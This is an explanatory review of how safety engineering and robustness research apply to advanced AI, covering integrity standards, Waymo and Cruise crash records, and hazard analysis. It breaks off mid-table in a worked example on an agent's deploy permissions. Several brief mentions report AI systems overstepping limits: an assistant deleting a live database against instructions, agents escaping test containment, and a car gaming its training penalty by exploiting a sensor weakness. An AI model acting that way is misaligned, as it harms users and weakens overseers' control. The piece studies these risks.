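# Applying software safety engineering and machine-learning robustness research to the risks of advanced AI

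## What are safety engineering and robustness research, and why apply them to advanced AI?

Safety engineering is the practice of designing systems so that they do not cause unacceptable harm, and of gathering evidence that they will not. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates its origin to around 1950, as a response to the dangers of space flight and some military technology. The first practitioners worried mostly about physical failure, such as a structure breaking or a chemical process overheating. Methods for software followed in the 1980s. More recently, self-driving cars and other autonomous machines have led engineers to ask whether a system can cause harm even when everything in it works as intended.

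Robustness research, a branch of machine learning, is a younger field. It studies how trained models fail when conditions change or when someone tries to make them fail.

Advanced AI means general-purpose models that are among the most capable, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, and agents, which are programs that use such a model to act through software tools. Builders of autopilots and reactor protection systems have long had to show, before a system enters service, that it is very unlikely to kill anyone. Developers of advanced AI now face a similar demand, which is the main reason to consider the older methods. Engineers disagree about whether those methods can work for advanced AI at all, because most of the methods rely on knowing how the system works.

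### The basic terms, applied to an autopilot

An autopilot may have a mode that holds the aircraft at a chosen altitude. Its designers begin by identifying the losses they want to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of hazard analysis, defines these as any losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. They can include deaths and the loss of the aircraft, the mission or sensitive information.

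A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, an autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command may do little harm at high altitude but can kill everyone on board just after take-off. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they control only some of the factors that turn a hazard into a loss. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose designers cannot choose the wind direction but can prevent the release of radioactive material. They add that a hazard must be a state worth preventing. Being in the air exposes an aircraft to danger, but it is not a hazard in this sense because aircraft are built to fly.

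A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check the system against it. For example, an autopilot's specification might require it to stay within 100 feet of the selected altitude and never command a descent steeper than a stated angle. A requirement to "fly safely" would be too vague to check.

Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. An autopilot can pass verification and still be dangerous, for example if its specification doesn't cover false altimeter readings.

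### Eight steps from the environment to the safety case

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give a simplified description of how engineers develop critical systems such as flight controls, with altitude hold as one example. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

1. Environment. The engineers describe the world in which the system will work: the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people involved. For an autopilot these people are trained pilots, not the general public.
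2. System requirements. These state the effect that the system should have on that world, such as keeping altitude within some range. They leave open how the system will achieve it.
3. Hazard analysis. The engineers look at the environment and the requirements together and search for circumstances that could lead to harm. Uncommanded pitch down is one such circumstance.
4. Safety requirements. These constrain the system and set tolerable failure rates. A typical aviation wording is that a failure should not occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. They also call for defence in depth, so that no single fault can bring about a catastrophe.
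5. Requirements validation. The engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Remedies can create hazards of their own: a fire suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail. The first five steps therefore repeat until nothing new turns up.
6. System specification. This document describes how the system is to work. Anyone who notices a new danger while writing it passes it back up, which reopens Step 5.
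7. Implementation and verification. The engineers build the system and establish that it satisfies the safety requirements. They may analyse it beforehand, or they may add a guard, a simpler and better-assured component that checks or blocks the actions of a less trusted one while it runs.
8. Safety case. A structured argument, backed by evidence, ties the earlier steps together and supports the decision to put the aircraft into service.

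### Why aircraft accidents point to validation

Step 7 looks like the most technical part of this process, and it has the best record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies on fairly elementary methods: code review, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They trace the failures to Step 5, and often further back to the steps before it. They presumably mean accidents in which an aircraft's systems played a part, and they give no count, so the claim is best read as the judgement of two experienced practitioners. The *STPA Handbook* describes similar cases outside civil aviation. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false sensor signals when they unfolded. Its designers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, so the software interpreted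 the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a function called MCAS. When a single sensor reported too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

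MCAS responded to the false readings as designed. The mistakes were made earlier. Boeing had rated unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem at once. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the failed sensor. The test pilots therefore never experienced the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault sets off in a real cockpit. The accident crews faced all of these and did not react as Boeing had assumed. In terms of the eight steps, Boeing's description of the environment was wrong about the pilots, and validation failed to catch the error.

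The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric trim, flew on by hand and landed. The hazard was present on both flights, but only the second ended in a loss.

### What changes when a system is trained

People write the rules of a conventional program, but nobody writes down how a finished machine-learning model should work. Developers choose a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, a body of data and a score for how wrong the outputs are. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce this score, which machine-learning researchers call the "loss", a term unrelated to the losses of safety engineering. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and further training shapes how it answers people.

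That leaves Step 6 without its usual content and Step 7 with little to check against, and these are the two steps that Bloomfield and Rushby find difficult for trained models of any kind. General-purpose models also make Steps 1 to 5 harder. Their makers intend them as components for a wide range of products, so the environment, requirements and hazards are unknown until someone builds an application, and the application's developers have to work them out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable models, reports that it was still unclear which hazardous events to look for. General-purpose models therefore undermine the step at which aviation has done best and make the steps at which it has done worst even harder.

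Developers fall back on testing, counting the model's errors on data held back from training or on newly collected tasks. With 10,000 independent test cases, the standard error of the measured failure rate is at most half a percentage point, but the estimate holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test cases. A statistical test therefore has to reproduce the mix of inputs that the system will receive in use, which engineers call its operational profile. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, likewise calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Nobody can write down the operational profile in advance for a model that millions of people will use however they choose.

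Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives later. A vision system trained on daytime photographs may fail at dusk. Language models and agents also face distribution shift, because their users, documents and software tools change after release. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and the technician believes it, which leads to the wrong action even though no single component appears to have failed. In their account, evidence of reliability holds only while the conditions under which it was gathered stay materially the same, so it no longer holds when the model, its documents or its tools change.

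An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. With images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. With language models, it is usually text that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Unlike in distribution shift, an opponent chooses the input, so a low failure rate no longer implies low risk. A model that fails on one input in a million performs very well on average, but an attacker who can find that input may use it repeatedly.

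### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is how rarely a system fails under the conditions it was designed for. Robustness is how well it keeps working when those conditions change or someone attacks it. The international standards that NIST quotes make much the same distinction, with reliability applying "under given conditions" and robustness "under a variety of circumstances". An autopilot that holds altitude for years in ordinary weather but fails when ice forms on one sensor is reliable but not robust.

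Usage varies between the fields, which causes some confusion when researchers read each other's work. A quality model from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, treats robustness as part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and turned them into measurements for AI agents. For robustness, they divide an agent's success rate under disturbed conditions by its normal success rate, capping the result at 1. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks, but only 60% once the instructions are reworded, scores 0.75. For consistency, they run each task several times, find the share *p* of successful runs, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores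 0.

A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that do not depend on raw ability, but engineers would not call an item that always fails reliable at all. By these measures, overall reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably more. The researchers excluded deliberate attacks from the study. They also kept their safety score out of the overall average, because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine.

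Safety differs from both. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. MCAS shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, since a train that stops at every doubtful signal is unreliable but does not harm its passengers.

### The risks in question

The risks of advanced AI fall into three categories: misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Accidents are failures that nobody intended. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop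 or correct it.

McDermid and colleagues call work on such risks "upstream" safety, because it concerns what a model can do before anyone has chosen a use for it. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a product in the setting where it is used. The same humanoid robot, for example, needs different precautions in a care home and in a factory. In the downstream view, the dangerous capabilities on AI companies' lists are not yet hazards, because they could serve harmless purposes. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might do so to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats.

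Some safety engineers doubt that loss of control deserves much attention. In a second paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call the existential threats remote and the focus on them a distraction. They would prefer work on the harm that "fairly good" systems can do when people use them. Events have since weakened the claim that the threats are remote. Pan and colleagues (September 2026) cite several cybersecurity evaluations in which agents broke through their nominal containment or reached real systems outside the test. The usual safeguards were reduced or switched off in those tests, so the results do not show how often containment would fail in ordinary use, but they do show that such failures are no longer hypothetical.

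### How little the fields had met by 2023

Software engineering researchers were slow to take up these questions. Gros, Devanbu and Yu (2023), in *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers*, tried to measure the gap. They picked 44 foundational works on long-term AI safety, drawing on the references of existing surveys, and counted the papers from 2012 to March 2023 that cited at least one of them.

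| Conferences in | Papers citing a foundational work | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 | 7,744 | 0.05% |
| Machine learning | 225 | 24,731 | 0.91% |
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 87 | 17,906 | 0.49% |
| Language processing | 40 | 15,561 | 0.26% |
| Computer vision | 17 | 21,192 | 0.08% |
| Programming languages | 0 | 1,550 | 0% |

One of the four software engineering papers actually appeared in a journal and was misfiled in the database. Lack of interest in AI cannot explain the low number, because by 2022 about a third of the papers at these conferences mentioned AI or machine learning in the title or abstract, up from 4% in 2012.

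Citations are a rough proxy, as Gros and colleagues acknowledge. Much robustness research helps with safety without citing the literature on long-term risk. The software engineering conferences they counted are also general ones, so the study provides little evidence about system safety specialists, who mostly publish elsewhere.

The figures describe the field in early 2023, and exchange between the two disciplines has increased since. Rabanser and colleagues presented their aviation-inspired measures at ICML, one of the machine-learning conferences in the table. Pan and colleagues reviewed the standard methods of reliability engineering and described what each would have to mean for an AI system. For example, a "repair" may now be a round of retraining. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis to the most capable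 models. It includes the hazard, absent in autopilots, that a deployed model turns out to be more capable than its safeguards allow for.

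## Which software-safety techniques still work when a program is trained rather than written?

Carmakers had to fit trained software into an established safety regime years before most people had heard of language models. Machine-learning components already performed tasks on which lives depend, such as detecting pedestrians, and the industry had a detailed standard for safety-critical software, ISO 26262. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) goes through the techniques listed in the standard and assesses which still make sense for a trained model. Since then, driverless taxis have provided a practical test on public roads.

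### Integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctions. Engineers identify the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and give each one an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The safety goal that addresses an event inherits its level, as does every requirement derived from that goal.

The level determines how rigorously developers must work. For each level, the standard marks a technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither. For example, it recommends graceful degradation, in which a failing system falls back to a reduced service, at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation about running independent duplicates in parallel at A or B, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

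*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that this scheme rests on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards) will fall to an acceptable level. The scheme does not measure how often the software fails. The principle is plausible for written code, because the techniques prevent or reveal programming mistakes. For a trained model, its plausibility depends on how many of the techniques still apply.

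### The audit of ISO 26262

Of the 75 techniques in the software part of the standard, 34 apply to units, the smallest pieces that developers build and test separately, and the rest apply to the architecture that connects the units. Salay and colleagues assumed that a trained model fills a single unit, such as a pedestrian detector, and that ordinary code links it to the rest of the car. They gave each technique one of three ratings.

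| Rating | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Testing inputs at the edges of the permitted range | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Usable | Fault injection, or damaging a component on purpose to see what happens | The tester can cut links in a neural network or change its values at random |
| Adaptable | Walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together | Reviewers cannot read a neural network as they read code |
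| Inapplicable | A ban on using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has no variable names |

About 40% of the unit-level techniques were inapplicable. The share was similar among all the techniques, the recommended ones and the highly recommended ones.

This figure gives every technique equal weight, although some matter much more than others. Losing the rule about variable names does no direct harm, since a neural network has no names to confuse. But the rule is meant to help people understand the program and notice mistakes, and they still need to do both when the program is trained. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique, so that developers of trained models could achieve it by other means.

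Many of the usable techniques are highly recommended, but most of these are highly recommended only at the lower integrity levels, where the risk is smallest. Salay and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it in detail. A likely reason is that extra rigour for written code largely means studying the code itself more closely. Tests that need only inputs and outputs suit every level. At higher levels, the standard puts more weight on formal inspection and on tracing how data and control pass through the program, and reviewers have little to inspect in a neural network.

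The follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki shows how much depends on being able to read the program. They asked what would happen if either a specification or an interpretable implementation were missing. For each integrity level *a*, they calculated the share of techniques that would survive:

S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) × R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

C(*m*) is 1 if technique *m* still works and 0 if it does not. R(*m*, *a*) is 1 for a recommended technique and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table shows the averages over the four levels. "Verification" here means only checking a design by review or analysis, without running it.

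| What is missing | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| An interpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testing keeps almost all of its score when nobody can read the model, but verification loses about three quarters. The scores hardly vary between integrity levels, so they do not reproduce the pattern in the earlier audit. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one omits design and coding rules and includes techniques with only an ordinary recommendation. It is safer to conclude that unreadable software limits the usable techniques at every level than that it does so mainly at the highest.

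Each row of the table also assumes that only one thing is missing, but a general-purpose model lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable implementation. A technique that fails when one is missing will also fail when both are, so by this scoring at most 26% of verification techniques and 52% of testing techniques could still work.

### Four obstacles

The most basic obstacle is that developers supply training data instead of a specification. Under ISO 26262, engineers refine the requirements from the whole system down to its units and check each step against the one before. This works only if every step has a complete specification. Nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples. A training set is always incomplete, and dangerous situations are often rare in it. Good performance on the training set doesn't verify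 the model, since training adjusts it to fit those examples.

Salay and colleagues did not think this ruled out trained components. Engineers can still trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard and specify what the data must cover. They can also use partial specifications. For instance, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, the car's software can reject any taller detection. AI companies publish documents on how their language models should behave, but people disagree about whether these count as specifications.

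A second difficulty is that a trained model's internal structure is unstable. Training on the same data can produce different results, and a small change in the data can rearrange a model internally while barely changing its behaviour. This makes faults hard to trace and prevents engineers from reusing parts of an earlier safety assessment. Developers of language models would face this problem repeatedly because they often release new versions.

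End-to-end learning makes the problem worse. In an experiment that Salay and colleagues cite, a neural network learned to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. Such a system has no units in the usual sense. Researchers may find parts of the network that seem to have distinct functions, but those parts emerged during training and may change in the next round of training. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard allow machine learning only within individual components.

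Large language models do not follow that recommendation. One network interprets the request, works out what to do and writes the answer, so the audit's assumption that the trained part is a small unit inside ordinary code does not hold. The 40% result is therefore optimistic for them. But an agent has ordinary code around the model, for example to run tools and check permissions, and the standard techniques apply in full to that code.

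The last obstacle is that trained systems can create hazards without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This excludes the danger that a driver may trust a working assistance system too much, stop watching the road and gradually lose the skill to take over. The definition does cover some strange failures. For example, a car might learn to avoid a penalty for tailgating by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer detects how close it is to the vehicle ahead. Engineers could trace that to a fault in the scoring used for training.

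### How the standards have changed

ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, deals with hazards of this last kind. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning whether a vehicle is safe when everything works as designed, given the limits of its sensors and algorithms and the ways people can be expected to misuse it. The draft that Salay and Czarnecki discussed in 2018 suggested driving scenarios and tests for the whole vehicle, but set no requirements for developing the software.

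A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is specifically about AI in production vehicles. It covers errors in AI components and "output insufficiencies", where a component's output is not good enough for safety. It also describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also gives no specific guidance on AI tools for software development, which matters more now that language models write so much code.

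ISO PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which is more provisional than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The project page *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, from the German standards institute DIN, gives June 2026 as the start date for work on a companion report.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety in any industry, sorts AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist. ISO and IEC began work on a fuller successor, TS 22440. UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case but lets developers choose their own techniques.

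### Operational design domains

A driverless taxi only has to cope with the conditions in which its developer allows it to drive itself. This set of conditions, called the operational design domain, can include the area, road layout, speed limits and weather. Engineers classify a vehicle as Level 4 if it does all the driving within its domain without needing human supervision.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started with a small domain and enlarged it. It opened a public service in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove about 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by 2024 its cars were driving 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix without a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the San Francisco domain in those years as roughly the city, without freeways. None of Waymo's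 main cities gets much snow.

A limited domain makes statistical evidence easier to interpret. It gives the company some control over the operational profile, so past driving on the same streets is some evidence of how the system will perform over the next million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to June 2026.

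| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rates include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about nine, would be far below 58.

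The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police, but does not adjust the other two rows. The data cannot be adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

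Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless fleet usually collides with other people's cars, so its record gives crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing this with human *crashes* per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

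Waymo has an interest in the result, so the independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is especially useful. They used a different method, reading the crash reports that companies had to send to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that they judged reportable over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

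Waymo's advantage varied widely by city. The IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven few miles there. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two studies count different kinds of crash in different years, and Teoh and colleagues compared the city with a wider area that includes Oakland. In both studies, Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

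Several objections remain:

- **Empty cars.** In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo vehicle, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but also a possible benefit to the public.
- **Weak comparison.** The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Doing better than that average does not show that a car is "safe", as Teoh and colleagues point out. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet and found more serious crashes per mile, though fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects the finding on serious crashes.
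- **Deaths.** The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, argued that Waymo had driven too little to show that it was saving lives. He was writing when it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, so his arithmetic is out of date. However, Waymo's main table still combines deaths with serious injuries.
- **One company.** Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors publish little or none, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

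Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Passing a stopped school bus is a hazard even when no child is crossing, but it enters the crash statistics only if the car hits someone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because the cars could pass school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

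### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a competing service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from the reports of an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The Cruise car accelerated towards the woman as she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. She then stopped in the next lane. The software predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it had no function for considering that possibility. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car hit her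 at 18.6 mph, but would have missed her if it had braked the moment she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

The software classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". It finally stopped because the system detected wheel slip. Otherwise it might have gone as far as 100 feet.

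The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was a severe example of a hazard without malfunction. Stopping by the roadside is usually safe, and the designers had made it the automatic response. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a longer analysis, points out that Cruise could have required the car to wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving, or kept safety drivers in its cars while the technology was still developing. Both were decisions about how to run the service that didn't require better machine learning.

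Cruise then handled the accident badly. Its remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging. Cruise acknowledges in its summary of the investigation that transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and that staff did not mention it aloud. The company later admitted giving the federal regulator a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

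Cruise suspended its public service for a long period, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Koopman agrees, but thinks the technical design and operating procedures also needed fundamental changes. Some staff had dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical". An organisation that thinks this way is likely to leave rare events out of its hazard analysis, even if its engineers are good.

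### What general-purpose models lack

The most important advantage of driverless taxis is that they operate in a bounded domain. Waymo could master Phoenix before it tried San Francisco, whereas a general-purpose model goes to users with every kind of purpose at once. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to assess a part as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the supplier has to analyse every possible arrangement, such as a motor on each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A language model can be used in an unlimited number of arrangements, so its supplier cannot analyse them all.

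A company that builds a narrow product on such a model, like a chatbot for a bank, can set its own boundary on the subjects the product covers. This boundary is harder to enforce than the limits of a Waymo car's service area, because a user may well persuade the chatbot to discuss other subjects, while a passenger cannot persuade the car to leave its area.

Researchers can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, using police records and traffic counts that go back decades. They can compare language models with people on particular tasks, such as writing code or answering medical questions, but they have no common unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. Conversations are a poor unit, because one about a recipe is hardly equivalent to one about a chemical weapon. Loss of control has no natural human baseline, since no human employee can run thousands of copies of themselves.

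Finally, driverless cars often have minor failures, which companies must report. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 crashes in their sample too slight for an ordinary driver to report. Engineers can learn from these minor crashes because a scraped bumper and a fatal crash may have the same cause, such as late braking.

General-purpose models make many small mistakes too, so the difference is one of degree. Many go unnoticed because users believe the answers. The mistakes may also have little to do with the worst outcomes. For example, a wrong date in a summary is almost no evidence of whether the same model would help someone make a weapon or try to avoid being shut down.

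## Can hazard analysis find an AI system's dangers in advance?

Carmakers can learn from minor collisions, but a developer of advanced AI may never see a minor version of the accident it most fears, so someone has to work out beforehand how that accident could happen. Engineers have several methods of hazard analysis for this, which differ mainly in their accident model, the set of assumptions about how accidents happen.

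### Failure modes, fault trees and HAZOP

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, write down each way that a component could fail, and trace the consequences. For a sensor that detects when a spacecraft has landed, the failure modes might be "stuck on", "stuck off" and "no power". FMEA is based on a model of accidents in which a component fails and the effects spread through the system.

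A fault tree starts from a bad event. Analysts work backward through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR, until they reach basic failures whose frequency they can estimate. Suppose a tank bursts only if its relief valve sticks and its pressure alarm fails, and each happens once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a million. Engineers using this method view an accident as a chain of events and prevent it by breaking the chain with a barrier or a spare part.

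HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow: no coolant, more pressure, flow in the wrong direction. This finds dangers that don't involve a broken part. But the team looks for departures from the designers' intention, and assumes that the intention itself was safe.

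Leveson and Thomas argue that all of these methods depend on dividing a system into parts. The analyst has to assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that feedback loops don't matter. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines. The assumptions fit an AI agent poorly, because it acts on its own earlier output and its behaviour depends on the documents, tools and people around it. FMEA is still a sensible way to examine the servers and power supplies the agent runs on.

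### Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson's main objection is that a system can cause a loss even when none of its parts has failed. Her paper *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) examines five space accidents and finds that in most of them the hardware and software worked according to their specifications. One was the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Investigators never confirmed the cause, but the most likely explanation is that the lander's software treated false signals from its legs as a landing.

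Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The sensors behaved as they always did when the legs unfolded, and the engines responded correctly to their commands.

The official report recommended more use of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. Leveson disagreed, because engineers devised these techniques for hardware that wears out at random, whereas every software error is a design error.

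The case is only limited evidence against the older methods, because the knowledge existed but did not reach the people who needed it. An analyst listing the ways a sensor can fail might well have written "false touchdown signal". The software was supposed to protect against a premature signal, but its detailed requirements never mentioned the unfolding of the legs. According to the accident report, designers or reviewers might have noticed the omission if the documents had explained what the protection was for.

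Leveson also cites Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety came most often from requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, both of which are hard to find by looking for broken parts.

Leveson and Thomas give a more everyday example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. Cars parked on a ferry do exactly that, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

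### Accidents as failures of control

*A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* presents Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), as a way to explain accidents that arise from interactions between parts, from software and from human decisions. In this model, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it within its safety constraints, and a broken part is one of many possible reasons for that.

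"Control" here includes air traffic controllers keeping aircraft apart, managers directing an airline's maintenance, and a regulator overseeing the airline. If every airline chose its own routes and times, the airspace would be dangerous even if each flight were sensible on its own.

Dobbe says any controller needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. Many accidents happen because the model no longer matches reality. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, analyses a lander crash in these terms. The computer switches off the thrusters because false feedback has made its model show the spacecraft as landed.

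Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis that follows from this model.

### A worked example: widening an agent's permissions

Suppose a company's coding agent can change code only in a test environment. The company's engineers want to let it deploy changes to the live service without anyone's approval. The manager who controls the agent's permissions has to decide whether to allow this.

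The analysis starts with the losses the company wants to avoid. Here they might be the destruction or leaking of customers' data, and the company losing control of its own service.

Next come the hazards, which are states of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten and leaving out causes such as "distracted operator", because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. Two hazards are enough for this example:

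- H1: The agent can change the live service in ways that staff cannot check or undo in time.
- H2: The live service runs with a serious flaw.

Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and the feedback each controller gets. The manager sets the agent's permissions, engineers give it tasks, and the agent acts on the live service. Test results, activity logs and incident reports provide feedback. Drawing the diagram may already reveal a problem, such as a manager who can grant permissions but never sees how the agent uses them.

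The most distinctive step is searching for unsafe control actions. Analysts take each action in the diagram and consider four ways it could lead to a hazard. The table shows these four ways for the action of giving the agent permission to deploy.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
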